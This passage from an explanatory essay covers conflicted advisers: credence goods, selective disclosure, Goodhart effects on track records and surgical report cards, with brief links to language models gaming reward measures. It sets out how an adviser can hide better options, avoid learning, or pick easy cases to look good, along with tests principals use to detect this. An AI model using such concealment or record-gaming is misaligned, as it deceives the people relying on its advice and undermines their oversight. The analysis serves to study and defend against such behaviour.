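| Customer gets the cheap treatment | Fixed | Not fixed |
| Customer gets the expensive treatment | Fixed | Fixed |

Customers discover a mistake only if they have a major problem and get the cheap treatment. If a car needs only oil and the mechanic fits a new engine, the driver goes home satisfied, because the car now runs and the driver believed the mechanic's claim that oil wouldn't be enough.

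Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the well-known tip of asking a mechanic to put the old part in the boot. This stops the mechanic from charging for a new part without fitting it. It does less to show whether the car needed a new part, unless the driver can tell that the old one was faulty. In their model, unnecessary work becomes a problem only when customers can check what the mechanic did, because otherwise a dishonest mechanic would charge for a new engine and save the expense of fitting it.

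The mechanic has a reason to make the cheap repair look worse if the expensive one earns more profit. Say the oil costs the mechanic 100 and the engine 1,000. If the prices are 150 and 1,300, the mechanic makes 50 on the oil and 300 on the engine, and will recommend an engine to everybody. If the engine sells for 1,050, the profit is 50 either way, and the mechanic loses nothing by telling the truth.

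Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that sellers will sometimes choose equal markups like these voluntarily. Customers can work out from the prices which treatment a seller would push, so they will pay more to a seller who has no reason to push either. The proof requires all customers to be alike, to accept treatment from whoever diagnoses them, and to be able to check which treatment they got. Customers must also know what each treatment costs the seller, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. The proof also assumes that sellers will be honest when they would earn the same either way.

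Dulleck and Kerschbamer point to garages that set standard times for each job and charge the same hourly rate for all of them as possible evidence of equal markups. But even if every hour is equally profitable, an unnecessary engine replacement brings in more profit than an oil change because it takes many more hours. This may not matter to a fully booked mechanic, who would have to turn away other work to do the longer job, but a mechanic with idle hours earns more by replacing the engine.

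### One patient and 180 dentists

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, found a similar pattern among dentists. In 2016 they sent one man in his twenties to 180 dentists, drawn at random from the 865 in the canton of Zurich. He had a small patch of decay confined to the enamel. At every visit he brought the same X-ray and asked for a check-up. Swiss treatment guidelines advise against filling such a tooth, and four dentists who helped with the study independently agreed that he should keep brushing well and have the tooth checked again in a year.

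Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28 per cent, recommended at least one filling. Their cost estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, about 550 dollars. Patients in Switzerland pay for most dental work themselves. These dentists each recommended between one and six fillings, and together they named at least 13 different teeth.

An ordinary patient who accepted a filling would never learn what would have happened to the tooth without it. The researchers could find out because their patient did not get the filling. A second X-ray after the study showed that the decay had not advanced, though this covers only the months of the study.

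Money seems to explain some of the results. Dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others, so the unneeded advice came more often from dentists with free time. Dentists who owned their practice, and so kept the profit, were also more likely to recommend fillings, although this evidence is weaker. The level of a practice's prices made no clear difference. Gottschalk and colleagues argue that this is to be expected because a dentist with free time gains from any filling that earns more than it costs.

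Some of the fifty may have made honest mistakes, which Gottschalk and colleagues say they cannot rule out. They chose a case that their four dentists considered very easy to diagnose, but the patient also had two even smaller patches of decay and a shadow under an old filling, which a careless dentist could have misread. Honest mistakes could even explain the link with waiting times, if dentists who are bad at diagnosis attract fewer patients.

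The effect of the patient's clothes is harder to explain by error alone. On half the visits he wore a good suit and an expensive watch, and on the other half cheap clothes and an old backpack. When he presented himself as an ordinary patient, 20 per cent of dentists recommended fillings if he wore the suit and 38 per cent if he wore the cheap clothes, though the X-ray was the same. One of the four dentists suggested, more charitably, that dentists may have expected the patient to skip later check-ups when he looked poorer, and wanted to fill the tooth while they could. Gottschalk and colleagues doubt this, because someone who brings his own X-ray evidently cares about his teeth.

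The 28 per cent therefore measures unneeded advice, and nobody knows how much of it was dishonest. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, classify all fifty recommendations as fraudulent, which is more than the experiment can show. In a laboratory experiment they review, professional car mechanics supplied unnecessary services more often than other participants did, and they suggest that the mechanics may have picked up rules of thumb in their training. Such a mechanic might criticise the cheap repair without intending to deceive anyone. The review also cites undercover visits to real garages, in which more than half of the repairs were unnecessary.

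The experiments also give some idea of how much the buyer's own knowledge helps. On half of his visits, the dental patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions, and that he was still waiting for an answer. This made little difference. On those visits 24 of 90 dentists recommended fillings, compared with 26 of 90 when he said nothing. Gottschalk and colleagues cite experiments in Chinese hospitals where showing knowledge had a much larger effect. Doctors who could profit from prescriptions gave antibiotics to 64 per cent of students who complained of flu-like symptoms, but to 39 per cent when the students showed that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics.

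The students already knew something about the rejected option that applied to any patient with the same complaint. The man in Zurich could only say that he might soon have another opinion about his own teeth. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that the dentists may have expected that they could justify their advice whatever he learned from the website.

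## Leaving better options unmentioned

The adviser can hide project C without saying anything false, whereas it would have to say something false about project B to talk the principal out of it. Suppose the adviser honestly forecasts 60 for project A and 80 for B, adds that B is riskier, and recommends B. The principal takes B. Everything the adviser said is true, but C had an expected value of 95, so the principal has lost 15 in expected value.

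An adviser that cared only about its squared error wouldn't recommend B and hide C, since C is easier to predict. An adviser that does so must want something else, perhaps a commission on B. Its record looks the same as that of an honest adviser that has never heard of C.

If the adviser had said that C was worth only 50, the principal would at least know that C existed. It could ask someone else about C, or watch how C turned out for another firm, and compare what it learned with the adviser's figure. When the adviser doesn't mention C, the principal has no figure to check and no particular reason to ask about other projects, because it thinks A and B are the only ones.

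An adviser that knows of a better project but doesn't mention it can truthfully say "B is better than A", but it would be lying if it said "B is the best project I know of". A careful adviser will make only the first kind of statement, and a principal could easily miss the difference.

Omitting C carries some risk, because if a rival firm funds it and does well, the principal may ask why the adviser never mentioned it. But the adviser can reply that it hadn't heard of C, and the principal may be unable to disprove this.

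### Why hiding things ought to fail

According to a well-known argument, concealment shouldn't work, at least against a listener who thinks about the speaker's motives. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller whose boxes each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may label a box with the number of apples or leave it blank, but may not lie. Grossman concludes that a sensible buyer will assume an unlabeled box is empty, since a seller with even three apples in the box would have gained by saying so.

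A simple version of the argument has only five kinds of box, holding 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 apples, all equally common. If no seller labelled their boxes, buyers would pay for the average, which is 50 apples. Sellers with 75 or 100 would then do better to label theirs. Once they do, the blank boxes hold 0, 25 or 50, and buyers will pay for only 25 apples, so sellers with 50 add labels too. That lowers the average of the blank boxes to 12.5, so sellers with 25 also add labels, and only the empty boxes remain blank. Economists call this unravelling.

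Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misstate them. The salesman could always reveal everything, so whatever he chooses to say must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the full facts would. But a buyer who understands how the salesman chooses what to say will be right on average. Estimates that are never too low and are right on average can't be too high either, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing anything relevant.

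This argument depends on conditions that advice often fails to meet. If they held, an adviser's silence about alternatives to B would make the principal suspect that a much better one existed, so the adviser would have to discuss them.

Grossman assumes that buyers know the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom notes that his own model in effect also lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An adviser can prove that C exists by describing it, but if it knows of nothing better than B, it can't prove that it isn't withholding a better option.

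Grossman also says that something must happen after the sale to reward sellers according to their true quality, such as the buyer opening the box and counting the apples. If the principal takes B, though, there is no comparable check on C.

Suspicion also helps the principal less than it helps the buyer of apples, who can offer less for a blank box. A principal who correctly suspects that a better project exists can search for it, hire a second adviser or refuse to pay the first one, but can't choose C without knowing what it is.

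### When the adviser may simply not know

The standard account of why unravelling stops comes from Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), on why company managers withhold information that would move their share price without affecting future earnings. Smith explains the mechanism in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. A manager may know nothing and, if so, can't credibly show it. Investors therefore can't tell whether a silent manager is ignorant or has bad news. Ignorant managers have average prospects, so a manager with bad news gets a better price by passing for one of them.

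The apple sellers can show how much this matters. Suppose that half of them have never counted their apples and so can't label their boxes. Those boxes hold 50 apples on average. Of all boxes, one in ten is an empty box whose seller knows it, and another one in ten is a box of 25 whose seller knows it. If both of these groups stay silent, the average blank box contains

(0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 25) / 0.7 = 39.3 apples

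The seller with 25 apples is now better off saying nothing, and the seller with none does very well. A seller with 50 still prefers a label. The result for other levels of ignorance is as follows:

| Share of sellers who haven't counted | Boxes that sellers knowingly leave blank | Apples a buyer expects in a blank box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10 per cent | 0 | 17.9 |
| 50 per cent | 0 and 25 | 39.3 |
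| 90 per cent | 0 and 25 | 48.4 |

Smith's proof holds for any continuous distribution of values. The more likely it is that the manager is uninformed, the better the news has to be before an informed manager will disclose it, although informed managers always disclose news that is better than average. Buyers in this model correctly work out what undisclosed items are worth on average, but they still overpay for the worthless ones.

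For an adviser, the bad news is that C exists. Suppose an adviser with a stake in B hides a better project half the time when it knows of one, and otherwise mentions it. The principal hears of nothing better than B and wonders whether the adviser is hiding something. If k is the chance that the adviser knew of a better project, the chance that it is hiding one is

0.5k / (0.5k + 1 − k)

| Chance that the adviser knew of a better project | Chance that a silent adviser is hiding one | Expected loss if the hidden project is worth 15 more |
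|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.8 |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent | 5.0 |
| 90 per cent | 82 per cent | 12.3 |

Say the principal could pay 3 for an independent search that would uncover any project the adviser was hiding. Leaving aside anything else it might find, the search is worth paying for in the second and third cases but not in the first. A principal who can't gauge how much the adviser knows can't tell which case applies. If the principal thinks the adviser is moderately well informed when the adviser knows nearly everything relevant, it will trust the adviser's silence far too much.

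An adviser that wants to hide an option gains by seeming less informed than it is, but this conflicts with its wish to look like an expert. A consultant who won the contract by claiming to have surveyed the whole market can't easily deny having heard of C, so a principal should probably write such claims down. Still, even an adviser with a deserved reputation for wide knowledge can plausibly have missed one project.

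Unravelling can also fail when the adviser is known to be fully informed, because most principals choose among a few options instead of adjusting a price. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses such listeners, including a shopper choosing between a few products. Suppose a buyer will pay a fixed price for a box if he expects it to hold at least 60 apples on average. The seller says only that the box holds at least 25. Boxes of 25, 50, 75 and 100 average 62.5, so the buyer accepts. Sellers with 75 or 100 apples make the sale without being more precise, so sellers with 25 or 50 can make the same statement without being identified. Similarly, an adviser with excellent evidence for B may say no more than it needs to, so the principal can't infer from a brief case for B that the evidence is weak.

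### Whether listeners are suspicious enough

The listeners so far have made no mistakes, but real people may. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on whatever the sender disclosed. The experimenters also asked senders and receivers what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of a sender who disclosed nothing.

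The senders' beliefs show that they withheld information knowingly. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. The receivers' actions also matched their own stated beliefs, so they seem to have drawn the wrong inference from silence rather than acted carelessly on the right one.

In the example with five kinds of apple box, this keeps concealment going even if every seller has counted their apples. Suppose buyers pay for 30 apples when a box is blank. Sellers with 0 or 25 apples leave their boxes blank, so blank boxes hold 12.5 apples on average and buyers overpay by 17.5. Buyers would have to open enough boxes to learn to pay for only 12.5. The seller with 25 would then start labelling, and the rest of the unravelling would follow.

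This is why the condition about feedback matters so much for advice. Someone who buys blank boxes will find out that they are disappointing, but a principal who takes B never discovers that there was anything to be suspicious about, and may be quite satisfied. The laboratory game was also easier because the receivers knew which piece of information the sender could have disclosed. I expect people to be even less suspicious about an option they have never thought of, but the experiment doesn't test that.

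Outside the laboratory, people don't always hide what the theory predicts they will. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and cites an analysis by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), which found that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often they do it. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news. Both motives are weaker for an adviser hiding C. A company's bad results eventually become public, and investors can then ask when the manager knew, but no results from C will emerge unless someone else tries it.

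### Advisers who never looked

Even if the principal later learns that C was the better bet, it can't tell from the advice whether the adviser hid C, looked for alternatives and missed it, or never looked. A principal that always assumes the worst will dismiss honest advisers for their mistakes, but one that accepts every claim of ignorance will let dishonest advisers escape blame.

An adviser can also deliberately avoid learning about better options. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies senders who choose what to learn without the receiver seeing that choice. Suppose the adviser earns a commission of 10 on B, and a thorough survey of the alternatives would cost it 2. If the survey found C, the adviser would have to mention C and lose the commission, or hide C and risk discovery. If it doesn't look, it saves the 2, keeps the 10, and can truthfully say that it knows of nothing better.

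A principal who punishes an adviser for concealing better options, but not for being unaware of them, gives the adviser a reason not to look for them. Punishing every omission equally removes that reason, but it also penalises an adviser that searched properly and was unlucky.

Asking the adviser which options it considered helps only in part, because it can leave some out of its answer. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a similar problem with trading records. An investor doesn't know how long a trader has been building a record, so the trader can hide poor returns by pretending that the record is shorter than it is. Similarly, an adviser that considered twelve projects can list only eleven.

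### Useful advice leaves things out

Even an honest adviser omits most of what it knows. If there are 200 possible projects and the principal has time to compare three, an honest adviser and one hiding a better option both leave out 197. The principal can't tell them apart by counting omissions, and reading about all 200 projects would defeat the purpose of having an adviser.

Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. In one equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, the salesman reports the facts most favourable to the product, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. If a salesman with ten test scores reports a 9 and two 8s, the buyer takes the other seven to be 8 or lower. The buyer isn't fooled, but knows much less than if the salesman had reported all ten.

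Leaving out a better option is sometimes the right thing to do. Grossman points out that a doctor who wanted to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers might have to give the patient four years of medical training. If understanding C would take time and effort worth 20 to the principal, an adviser that leaves it out makes the principal 5 better off. But a dishonest adviser can also claim that a project is too complicated when it takes five minutes to explain, and a principal who has never heard of the project can't judge whether the claim is true.

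### Asking whether there is anything better

The simplest response is to ask the adviser directly whether it knows of any option that it thinks would be better for the principal than B. An adviser that is hiding C must then mention it, lie or avoid the question. The answer "no" is a claim about what the adviser knows, and the principal can check it without seeing C's outcome. An old email praising C would be enough to show it was false.

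How much this deters an adviser depends on how likely such evidence is to turn up. If the commission on B is 10 and the principal would discover a lie one time in twenty, a purely calculating adviser will lie unless the penalty is more than 200. Some advisers that would keep quiet may still refuse to lie outright, and asking them the question is enough to prevent the deception.

Theory gives some support for investigating what the adviser knew. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) models investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has received information, and shows that the firm withholds less as this becomes more likely. Similarly, when half of the apple sellers haven't counted, a seller with 25 apples gains by leaving the box blank. But if a buyer has more than about a 53 per cent chance of finding out whether the seller counted, that seller does better to label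 the box, although a seller with an empty box still loses nothing by leaving it blank.

If the principal asks whether the adviser knows of a better option than B, a truthful "no" doesn't show that B is the best option or that the adviser looked for a better one. The adviser may also have its own idea of "better". It could rule out option C because C takes a year longer, without telling the principal why. More specific questions leave less room for this. The principal can ask which options the adviser considered, which had a higher expected value than B, and why it rejected them. The principal should notice if the adviser replies only that B is a strong choice, because that doesn't answer these questions.

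### Using options the principal already knows

The principal can also test the adviser on cases where it already knows a good option, without telling the adviser. If the principal knows about C and the adviser recommends B without mentioning C, the principal has caught an omission it would normally miss. It doesn't have to carry out C, as long as it has good independent grounds for thinking C is the better project.

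A few tests in which the principal already knows a good option will expose an adviser that often omits good options, but not one that rarely does. An adviser that leaves out the known option half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten tests. One that leaves it out one time in twenty has about a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten, and the principal would need 59 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

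An adviser may fail a test because it didn't know about the option, so failure doesn't prove concealment. The principal can make ignorance less plausible by including a description of C in the papers it gives the adviser, though the adviser might still overlook it. The principal can also compare how often the adviser omits options when it stands to gain from the omission and when it doesn't. Suppose the adviser leaves out 30 of 100 known options that compete with its own products, but only 10 of 100 that don't. Self-interest would explain the gap, but so would never having studied its competitors. To rule out the second explanation, the principal would need evidence that the adviser knew both groups of options equally well.

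Passing is harder to interpret, because the principal can only test with options it knows. These are likely to be the more familiar ones, which the adviser may expect the principal to have heard of. An adviser that hides only the projects the principal couldn't have found for itself will pass every time.

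## Goodhart effects when advisers are judged on their record

Testing an adviser on options the principal already knows takes work, and most principals do something simpler. They look at how well each adviser's past recommendations turned out, and keep the advisers with the best results. They want low regret, and they treat good results as a sign of it. In expected values, a short sum links the two:

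value of the followed option = value of the best available option − regret

A long enough record gives a good estimate of the left-hand side, but not of the first term on the right, unless the adviser happened to recommend the best option. This doesn't matter when comparing two recommendations about the same decision. The best available option is the same for both, so the recommendation with the better expected result also has the lower regret. But advisers usually work on different decisions, so an adviser can improve its results either by choosing better or by finding decisions where even a mediocre choice turns out well.

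### Easy cases and hard cases

Suppose there are two kinds of case, with these expected results:

| | Best option | Second-best option |
|---|---|---|
| Easy case | 90 | 85 |
| Hard case | 40 | 10 |

One adviser takes only easy cases and always recommends the second-best option. Its results average 85 and its regret is 5. Another takes only hard cases and always recommends the best option, so its results average 40 and its regret is zero. A principal that ranks advisers by results will put the easy-case adviser 45 points ahead.

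If half of all cases are hard, the two advisers together produce an average of 62.5. If the principal trusts the ranking, dismisses the hard-case adviser and gives all the work to the other one, which keeps recommending the second-best option, the average falls to 47.5. Dismissing the easy-case adviser instead would have raised it to 65.

The ranking also rewards advisers more for taking easy cases than for improving their advice. An adviser that has been choosing the second-best option in hard cases can gain 30 points by learning to choose the best one, but it can gain 75 by switching to easy cases. Even an adviser that never makes a mistake will rank below the easy-case adviser if more than a tenth of its cases are hard. When an adviser turns down a hard case, the outcome of that case doesn't appear on its record.

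### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a measure weakens its link to what it was meant to track. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds, only one of which requires an adviser that is trying to get a good record.

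Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a principal selects on an imperfect measure. An adviser with outstanding results is probably better than average, but it has probably also been lucky, so choosing the adviser with the highest score selects for both skill and luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four kinds of Goodhart effect, because every inexact measure is subject to it.

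In the extremal kind, selection goes beyond the range in which the measure worked. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. An adviser with a success rate of 80 per cent may well have better judgement than one with 60 per cent. But an adviser with a rate of 99 per cent more likely recommends only sure things like project A, and its regret could be higher than any other adviser's. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this kind is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply instead of gradually.

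Causal Goodhart effects come from something the principal does. Normally, good choices lead to successful projects, which lead to good records. Suppose the principal starts putting extra money into every project that is about to fail. Results improve without any improvement in regret, so a good record no longer distinguishes good choices from bad ones. This can happen even if the principal understands the effect.

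The adversarial kind requires another party with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, which may not be true, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. An adviser that turns down hard cases to protect its record does much the same thing. It needn't wish the principal harm, because the principal gave it a motive by rewarding good records. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models optimised against an imperfect measure of quality. It found no adversarial effect to study because its models weren't capable enough to manipulate the measure on purpose, and it warns that its trends may break down once models can do so.

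### Choosing the best of many advisers

A principal who chooses among many advisers can produce a large Goodhart effect even if no adviser is trying to cause one. Suppose the advisers' average regrets have a standard deviation of 5, and luck adds a standard deviation of 12 to their average results, about as much as in a record of eleven projects as risky as B. If both are normally distributed, the results have a standard deviation of 13, the square root of 25 + 144.

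*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a simple rule for this situation. The share of the winner's lead that is genuine equals the square of the correlation between the measure and the goal, which here is 25/169, or about 15 per cent:

| Advisers compared | Winner's expected lead over the average | Part due to lower regret | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| 100 | 32.6 | 4.8 | 27.8 |
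| 1,000 | 42.1 | 6.2 | 35.9 |

Comparing more advisers does not change the genuine share of the winner's lead, but it does increase the amount due to luck. The principal still gains by choosing the winner, provided it expects only 15 per cent of the lead to last. A longer record also helps, because with four times as many projects the standard deviation due to luck would fall to 6 and the genuine share would rise to 41 per cent.

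Now suppose that luck has averaged out, and the 12 points come from some advisers having easier cases than others. The table is the same, but more years of data no longer help, because an adviser who gets easy cases every year looks good every year. This could happen without anyone planning it, for example if the advisers work in different towns.

It gets worse if the advisers with easy cases are also the careless ones, perhaps because easy cases give them little practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when the error in a measure depends on the goal. For normal distributions, the genuine share of a high score is

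(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is the covariance between them, which is negative if a high value of one tends to go with a low value of the other. Here the goal is low regret and the error is how easy the cases are, so a is 25 and b is 144. If the correlation between them is −0.5, c is −30 and the genuine share is −5/109, or about −5 per cent. The winner among 100 advisers would then have a regret about 1.2 points higher than the average adviser's, and the principal would do better to choose at random.

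More reassuringly, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that raising the measure always improves the goal too, but they assume that the goal varies more than the error. That seems a poor assumption for advisers, because their cases may easily differ more than their judgement does.

This assumes normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. Suppose instead that one adviser in a thousand happens to come across an opportunity worth a thousand times the usual amount, as can happen in investing. The best record among several thousand advisers will almost certainly belong to one of these, whether or not that adviser has good judgement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error has a thicker tail of extreme values than the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi add an example in which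 large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, so that pushing the measure up without limit drives the goal down to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this work to general-purpose AI and argues that what developers train a system to do is at best a proxy for what they want.

The theory shows that Goodhart effects depend heavily on the tails, but it doesn't establish which kind of tail real measures have. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that this needs to be studied.

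### Surgeons' report cards

The best-known evidence on case choice comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing individual surgeons' death rates for coronary bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. A surgeon's record covered only patients who had the operation, so it didn't show what happened to those the surgeon turned down.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, included those people by studying heart attack patients as well as bypass patients. They used national records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the American public insurance for the elderly, which included about 970,000 patients who had a bypass and 1.77 million who went to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons can usually choose whom to give a bypass, but a heart attack is an emergency, and hospitals admit nearly everyone who survives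 long enough to arrive. Heart attack patients therefore include many who might have had a bypass but didn't. Dranove and colleagues compared the changes in the two states with the changes elsewhere over the same years.

Among patients who had the operation, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states after the report cards were introduced, but these patients were also healthier to begin with. Dranove and colleagues measured illness by how much a patient's hospital care had cost in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994 that cost fell by 7 per cent for bypass patients in the two states and hardly changed elsewhere. For heart attack patients it rose by similar amounts everywhere, so the elderly in New York and Pennsylvania weren't simply getting healthier.

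Heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before did worse after the report cards were introduced. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points more than those of healthier patients (the overall rate was 9.4 per cent), and their repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point more (the overall rate was 5.5 per cent). The effect on deaths is less clear, because they rose by 0.8 points assuming the New York report cards took effect in 1993, but not significantly assuming they took effect in 1991. Healthier patients had more bypasses and benefited slightly. Hospital spending rose by about 4 per cent. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

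The link between refusing patients and harming them is weaker than it first appears, though. In the main analysis, sicker heart attack patients were about as likely to get a bypass as before. The rate fell, by about one percentage point, only when Dranove and colleagues used three neighbouring states for comparison. The use of angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery without surgery, fell more consistently, even though the bypass report cards didn't cover it. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about every invasive treatment for very sick patients. If this plausible explanation is right, much of the harm may have come from that wider caution rather than from surgeons picking easy cases.

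Surgeons' own accounts do suggest that they selected patients. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Not all the sorting of patients was harmful. Sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them.

### The dispute over the report cards

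Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, studied New York from 1991 to 1999 and reached a more favourable view. After the state named a hospital as having unusually high mortality, the hospital did about 5 fewer bypasses a month over the next year, roughly a tenth of a typical hospital's total. The drop was among healthier patients, while the number of high-risk patients didn't change significantly. This suggests that healthier patients were choosing to go elsewhere, rather than that the hospitals were avoiding sick patients. The named hospitals' adjusted death rate then fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8 per cent.

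Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, because hospitals the state picks out for bad results have often had bad luck too, and their results would improve even if they changed nothing. The study also contradicts Dranove and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because comparing named hospitals with the rest wouldn't reveal whether every hospital in New York had grown warier of sick patients. Cutler and colleagues had data only on patients who got a bypass, and say they can't tell whether the patients who left had surgery elsewhere or not at all.

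Other evidence is mixed. A 2007 study by Glance and colleagues, discussed in Healthcare Economist's *Are high-quality cardiac surgeons less likely to operate on high-risk patients* (2007), found that New York's better surgeons treated more high-risk patients, though these surgeons may only have been more likely to record their patients as high-risk. *Cardiac surgery report cards*, a review of the evidence, notes that deaths from heart surgery were falling across the country, including in states that didn't monitor quality, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from publishing report cards.

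The records' effect on careers is clearer. According to MDedge, Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein found that surgeons with poor ratings in New York's reports were more likely to retire or stop practising, though they found no sign that the reports moved patients towards better-rated hospitals. Whether this selection removed the worst surgeons or those with the hardest patients to treat depends on how well the state adjusted the ratings for patients' illness.

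### Outcomes that look good when someone checks

So far the record has shown the true value of each followed option. Often it shows only how the option looks on the day someone assesses it, which adds another term to the sum:

recorded result = value of the best available option − regret + whatever the assessment misses

Suppose a factory can keep up its maintenance and make 70 this year, or cut it and make 90 this year but pay 40 for repairs the year after next. Cutting maintenance nets only 50, a regret of 20. If the principal checks the adviser's results in December, the adviser will score better by recommending the cut. It can also forecast 90 for the year and be exactly right.

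With case choice, a principal comparing two recommendations for the same decision would still have ranked them correctly. This fault reverses even that ranking, because the principal has the wrong value for the option it took.

The cost may also fall on somebody else. If cutting maintenance causes a leak that costs the town downstream 40, that loss will never appear in the factory's accounts, however long the principal waits. A principal who cares about the town would have to count the town's losses separately.

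Surgical records can also miss harm that appears after the outcome is measured. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common published measure is death during the hospital stay or within 30 days of the operation. Under this measure, a patient who goes home after a week and dies on day 40 counts as a success. Users who rate a language model's advice before acting on it are judging even earlier, when they can assess only how good the advice looks.

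### How far better measures can go

A principal can judge advisers more accurately by using better measures, waiting longer and adjusting for difficulty. Suppose the principal learns that advisers average 87 on easy cases and 20 on hard ones, and scores each adviser relative to the average for that type of case. The easy-case adviser, with 85, now gets −2, and the hard-case adviser, with 40, gets +20, so the better adviser ranks higher.

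The adjustment works as long as the adviser can't tell hard cases apart any better than the principal can. Suppose half of the hard cases are milder than they look on paper, so that the best option yields 60 and the second best 20, while in the other half they yield 20 and 0. The averages are still 40 and 10. An adviser that accepts only the milder cases and always picks the second-best option averages 20, as does one that accepts only the severe cases and always picks the best. Both get an adjusted score of zero, although the first has a regret of 40 and the second has none.

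Doctors face this problem with the models that predict their patients' risk. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* explains that if a model underestimates the danger in the hardest cases, a cardiologist who accepts them will wrongly appear to underperform and will be anxious to avoid such patients.

Another approach is to leave the hardest cases out of the measure. New York also published death rates for angioplasty, and in 2006 it stopped counting heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study of 45,977 such patients that compared New York with four other states before and after the change. Cardiovascular Business reports that angioplasty increased more in New York than in the other states, and deaths in hospital fell more. This is good evidence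 that the old measure kept patients from treatment and that changing it helped.

*Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* finds that treatment became more common after the state stopped counting patients in shock in doctors' records, but was still less common than among similar patients in Michigan. Excluding these cases also gives doctors a new way to cheat, since they can protect their records by describing risky patients as being in shock. And the records no longer show how well anyone treats the excluded patients.

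Using several measures can make them harder to game. Chen (2011), in *Why are health care report cards so bad (good)?*, presents a model in which multiple measures reveal which providers are good without giving any provider a reason to turn patients away. But this depends on every provider seeing the same mix of patients. If referring doctors send providers different mixes, the better provider may have to turn some patients away to show how good it is.

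Dranove and colleagues suggest that report cards cover everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who has a given operation, so that a hospital couldn't improve its record by not operating. This deals with case choice directly, at least where patients arrive before anyone can turn them away. It is harder to do for consultants, because nobody keeps a list of the clients who might have asked for advice.

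A principal that waits longer before judging the adviser can see drawbacks that appear later, but it has to keep using the adviser in the meantime, and other events have more time to affect the result. It still learns only about the option it followed.

Adjusting for difficulty also compares advisers with each other rather than with the best option available. If every adviser overlooks project C, the best recommendation any of them can make is B, which is worth 80. An adviser that always recommends B will get the highest score any adjustment can give it, but will still have a regret of 15.

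## Advisers with aims of their own and greater ability

So far the adviser has mostly wanted a good score or record, and has cared which option the principal takes only as a way to get one. But an adviser that wants the principal to take a particular option for some other reason, perhaps a commission, may accept a worse score to bring that about, so it matters how much worse the score would have to be.

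### The mayor and the banquet hall

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier imagines a small-town mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a private banquet hall. She asks the weather forecaster how likely it is to rain, and books the hall if the chance is high enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books it.

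Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast is 50 per cent or more, and pays the forecaster 100 minus 100 times the squared error. If the true chance of rain is 30 per cent, an honest forecast earns him 79 on average and a forecast of 50 per cent earns him 75. Lying costs him 4, so he will do it if the kickback is more than 4. With a kickback of 9, he will say 50 per cent whenever the true chance is between 20 and 50 per cent.

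Boutilier adjusts the payment to offset the kickback. If the mayor deducts 9 whenever she books the hall, the forecaster ends up with 79 for honesty and 75 for the lie, as if there were no kickback. Boutilier proves that every payment scheme that makes honesty the best policy is an ordinary proper score minus whatever the adviser gains from the decision.

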